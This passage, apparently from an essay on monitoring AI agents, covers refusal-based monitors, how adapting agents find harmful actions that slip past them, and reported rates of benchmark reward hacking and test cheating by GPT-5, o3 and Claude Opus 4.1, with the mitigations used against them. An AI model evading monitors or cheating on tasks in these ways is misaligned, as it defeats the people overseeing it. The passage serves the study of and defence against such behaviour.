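When agents adapt, the main argument for refusing actions that the monitor cannot analyze is that refusal favors actions it can analyze. Refusal works only on gaps that the monitor detects, so it does not help where an analyzer's model is wrong, as with `rm` and junctions. If the 5% of other harmful actions that get through have something in common, they form a second gap that selection can favor in the same way, and developers then have to find and close it. *The Verification Horizon* argues on similar grounds that no fixed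 reward stays effective as models improve, and that graders have to change with them. Adding a quality check on tasks and monitoring of the agent's behavior reduced the share of benchmark tasks passed by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share passed legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

A detailed reason for a refusal helps an agent restate a harmless action, but it also helps an agent find a harmful version that passes. Anthropic sends each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Such instructions can help, though unevenly. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects.

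Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop had a larger effect on those projects. When the models could report a faulty task and end the attempt by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An agent that can escalate an action itself has less reason to keep retrying after a refusal, as long as its training does not count asking for help as a failure.
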